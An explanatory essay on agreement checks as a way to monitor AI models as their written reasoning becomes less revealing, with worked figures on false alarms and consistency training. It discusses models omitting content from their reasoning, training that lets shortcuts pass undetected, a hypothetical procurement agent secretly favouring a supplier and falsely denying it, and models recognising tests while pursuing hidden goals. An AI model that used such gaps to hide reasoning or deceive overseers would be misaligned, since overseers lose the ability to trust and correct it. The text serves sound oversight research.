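According to the AI Security Institute, effective monitoring can detect when a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues strategies nobody approved. An agreement check compares a model's answer to a whole question with the answer its sub-answers imply, so it is mainly useful for detecting mistakes. How much overseers need such a check depends on how well they can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning.

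### The case for reading a model's reasoning

Korbak and colleagues consider written reasoning a unique opportunity because a monitor can search it for signs that a system intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. For example, deleting a file may look routine until a monitor reads the system's reason for doing it.

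The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning is strongest if models can't do hard tasks without writing out their steps. A model that can do a hard task silently may still write out its reasoning, but the text may leave out the decisive step. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor this text fragile for reasons like this. They expect monitoring to miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

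### How much models can now do silently

This condition became much weaker in 2026. GPT-6 Astra's limit for mathematics without written working is 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for earlier models. As 凤凰网科技 explains, this is an estimate of how hard the problems are for students, not how long the model takes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports the AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes and gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour for its own estimate. These figures are 50% time horizons, which means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

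A monitor has fewer chances to notice a problem when a model works silently for longer stretches. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and the model has to write down a result each time it reaches its limit for silent work. It would need at least 80 stretches if that limit were equal to 6 minutes of the person's work, and at least 12 if it were equal to 40 minutes. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and the time a person needs is only a loose guide to the number of dependent steps.

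The institute also explicitly instructed models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often models omit content this way in ordinary use.

In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make systems monitorable are weakening faster than they expected. The institute sees no sign that this trend will reverse on its own, but it still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

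### The link to pretraining

The trend may be hard to stop because it is connected to pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle used two proxies for monitorability, a model's performance without a chain of thought and its ability to control what its chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improved performance without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

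The logarithm of a model's perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

where the sum runs over all N tokens of a text and p is the probability the model gave to each one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the log-perplexity of models released since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured them all on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token used to grow by about 2% a year and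 now grows by about 17%. Progress on other kinds of text may differ.

draganover, whose evidence points the same way, wants all leading developers to publish both perplexity and a measure of what their models can do silently. Both sets of evidence concern what models can do silently. That monitoring will become harder is a further inference, and OpenAI calls its two proxies imperfect. A model might continue to write out steps that it could take silently. But lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, so developers can't easily give it up to keep reasoning visible.

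### What an agreement check could add

An overseer can run an agreement check without seeing the model's written reasoning or hidden states, and without an answer key, which overseers often lack. The check works with a commercial model that answers immediately or whose provider shows only a summary of its reasoning.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved monitorability by asking models follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning that the models wrote in reply. This result is encouraging for agreement checks but doesn't show that they would work, because they compare only the answers.

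Agreement checks are probably most useful for choosing which answers to study more closely. Replacing a representation inside a model, or having an expert go through its reasoning, takes too long to do for every answer.

### How many flags would be right?

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to composed questions and uses a shortcut for 50 of them. The check flags 60% of the shortcuts, or 30 answers. It misses the other 20, perhaps because the model has stored both the separate facts and a direct link to the answer. It also flags 10% of the 950 other answers, or 95, because of slips or badly worded sub-questions. The share of flags that are right is

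30 / (30 + 95) = 30/125 = 24%

About three in four of the 125 flagged answers are false alarms. The check is still useful, because only 5% of answers picked at random would be shortcuts. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes per answer, reviewing the flagged answers takes about 21 hours, or 42 minutes for each shortcut found. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would take 167 hours, or 200 minutes for each shortcut, but would also find the 20 that the check missed.

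The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common shortcuts are. If the model used shortcuts for 200 of the 1,000 answers, the same check would raise 200 flags, of which 120, or 60%, would be correct. If it used them for 10, the check would raise 105 flags, of which only 6 would be correct. If newer models use shortcuts for a smaller share of their answers, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

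Repeating the check, like repeating a sub-question, helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next:

| Rule for flagging an answer | Errors | Shortcuts flagged | Other answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | – | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Flagged in both of two checks | independent | 18 | 9.5 | 65% |
| Flagged in at least two of three checks | independent | 32.4 | 26.6 | 55% |
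| Flagged in both of two checks | the same each time | 30 | 95 | 24% |

If errors are independent across checks, requiring two flags out of two removes nine tenths of the false alarms, because the false alarm rate falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But it misses 32 of the 50 shortcuts. Requiring two flags out of three finds slightly more shortcuts than a single check and still removes most of the false alarms. If the errors are the same each time, the overseer learns nothing from the extra queries.

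Real errors would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 60 of the 95 false alarms come from faulty sub-questions, which produce the same mismatch every time, and the other 35 come from random slips. After a second check, about 61 false alarms remain. If the model doesn't know the missing fact in the 30 shortcut cases, all of those remain too, and about 33% of the remaining flags are right. Rewording the sub-questions could remove more false alarms, but only if the wording is at fault. It wouldn't fix a sub-question that asks about an unnecessary step.

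Each agreement check also takes one extra query per hop, so a four-hop question needs four. Checking 1,000 two-hop answers once takes 2,000 extra queries, and checking them three times takes 6,000.

### Tasks without clear parts

A question about a singer's mother has two obvious parts, but an AI agent's decision to rewrite a piece of software or recommend a medical treatment is much harder to break down. Two experts might choose different sub-questions, and the model could have reached a sound decision by a route that neither considered.

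The same problem affects the difficult math problems that GPT-6 Astra can solve silently. An overseer could take the intermediate results from a published solution and ask the model for each one. If the model got one wrong, it might have taken a shortcut or found a proof that didn't need that result. To choose the right sub-questions, the overseer would have to know how the model solved the problem, which is what the check was meant to reveal.

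Agreement is also weak evidence about a model's goals. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a company might secretly favour a supplier that happens to be the cheapest. The agent correctly answers that the company wants the lowest price and that this supplier offers it. These sub-answers support its choice, so it passes the check. If the overseer asks whether the agent favours the supplier, the agent could give the same false denial every time.

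A flag doesn't necessarily indicate danger either. A check might flag a model that has memorised that Lula was the mother of the singer of "Superstition", which is harmless. The safety question is whether a model can work out how to do something harmful without showing this in its written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues argue that researchers should study this by having agents attempt realistic tasks while another model reads their reasoning.

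### Training models to agree with themselves

Developers could also train models for agreement. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models arise because training usually scores each answer separately. A model can then give a sensible answer in each conversation while changing its view to suit each user, which shows up only when the conversations are compared.

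They propose a score φ for a group of related answers, which is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. One way to use it is to train the model to maximise

ordinary training score + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much agreement matters. If 20% of the groups are inconsistent, the average φ is −0.2. For a composed question, φ could be 0 when the model's answer matches the one its own sub-answers lead to.

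Agreement checks are appealing partly because they often need no answer key. Pres and colleagues expect judging whether two answers are consistent to be much easier than producing consistent answers, so another language model could do the judging. They also expect more consistent models to be easier to audit. Their paper supports these expectations with arguments and reports no experiments of its own.

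The difficulty for monitoring is that a model can learn to agree with itself in several ways. Suppose it answers "Lula" from a stored link but names Michael Jackson as the singer of "Superstition" and Katherine as his mother. The check flags this mismatch. Each of the following changes would remove it:

| What the model learns | Answer by way of the sub-answers | Answer to the whole question | Does it still use the shortcut? |
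|---|---|---|---|
| The right singer, while keeping the link | Lula | Lula | yes |
| To use its sub-answers, but not the right singer | Katherine | Katherine | no |
| The right singer, and to use its sub-answers | Lula | Lula | no |
| To reply "I don't know" to everything | none | none | it gives no answer |

The ordinary training score should discourage "Katherine" and "I don't know", since neither is correct. Pres and colleagues recommend combining agreement with ordinary training, because a model could otherwise avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers. But both ways of reaching "Lula" get full marks, and learning one missing fact may be easier than learning a new way to answer.

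If training mostly fills in missing facts, the check can stop detecting shortcuts that the model still uses. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose the model still uses shortcuts for 50 answers after training, but the check now flags only 5 of them, along with 19 other answers. The share of answers that pass rises from 87.5% to 97.6%. Someone who saw only this increase might conclude that the model had almost stopped using shortcuts, although it uses them as often as before.

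It is not known whether this would happen with sub-questions, but experiments on related kinds of training give some reason for concern. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can make models more likely to agree with a user's mistaken views. Africa and Mani used models deliberately built to have particular flaws, so their result shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary models.

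OpenAI accidentally let the content of some models' chains of thought affect their rewards during reinforcement learning, which could have taught the models to write reasoning that looked good to the grader. The company concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably not substantial. Redwood Research judges in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Some accidental pressure on a signal may therefore do little damage, but deliberate training for agreement would probably apply much more.

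Pres and colleagues acknowledge that agreement in a model's behaviour or explanations does not guarantee honesty. They also discuss the more speculative risk that a model required to behave consistently in many settings might develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it. If its goals were bad, it could then pursue them consistently while appearing harmless. Pres and colleagues do not consider these objections decisive, because deception should be harder to sustain when a model's answers have to fit together across many tests.

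That reply is more convincing if the tests differ in kind. Developers could train on some sub-questions and keep others for monitoring, but a model that had learned the missing facts would pass both sets and could still use its stored links. A better test would change the intermediate answer. For example, developers could tell the model to imagine that Michael Jackson sang "Superstition" and ask for the singer's mother. A model that still answered "Lula" would probably be using the link or ignoring the instruction. Developers would also have to keep this test out of training, since a model could learn to follow such instructions while still using the link for ordinary questions.
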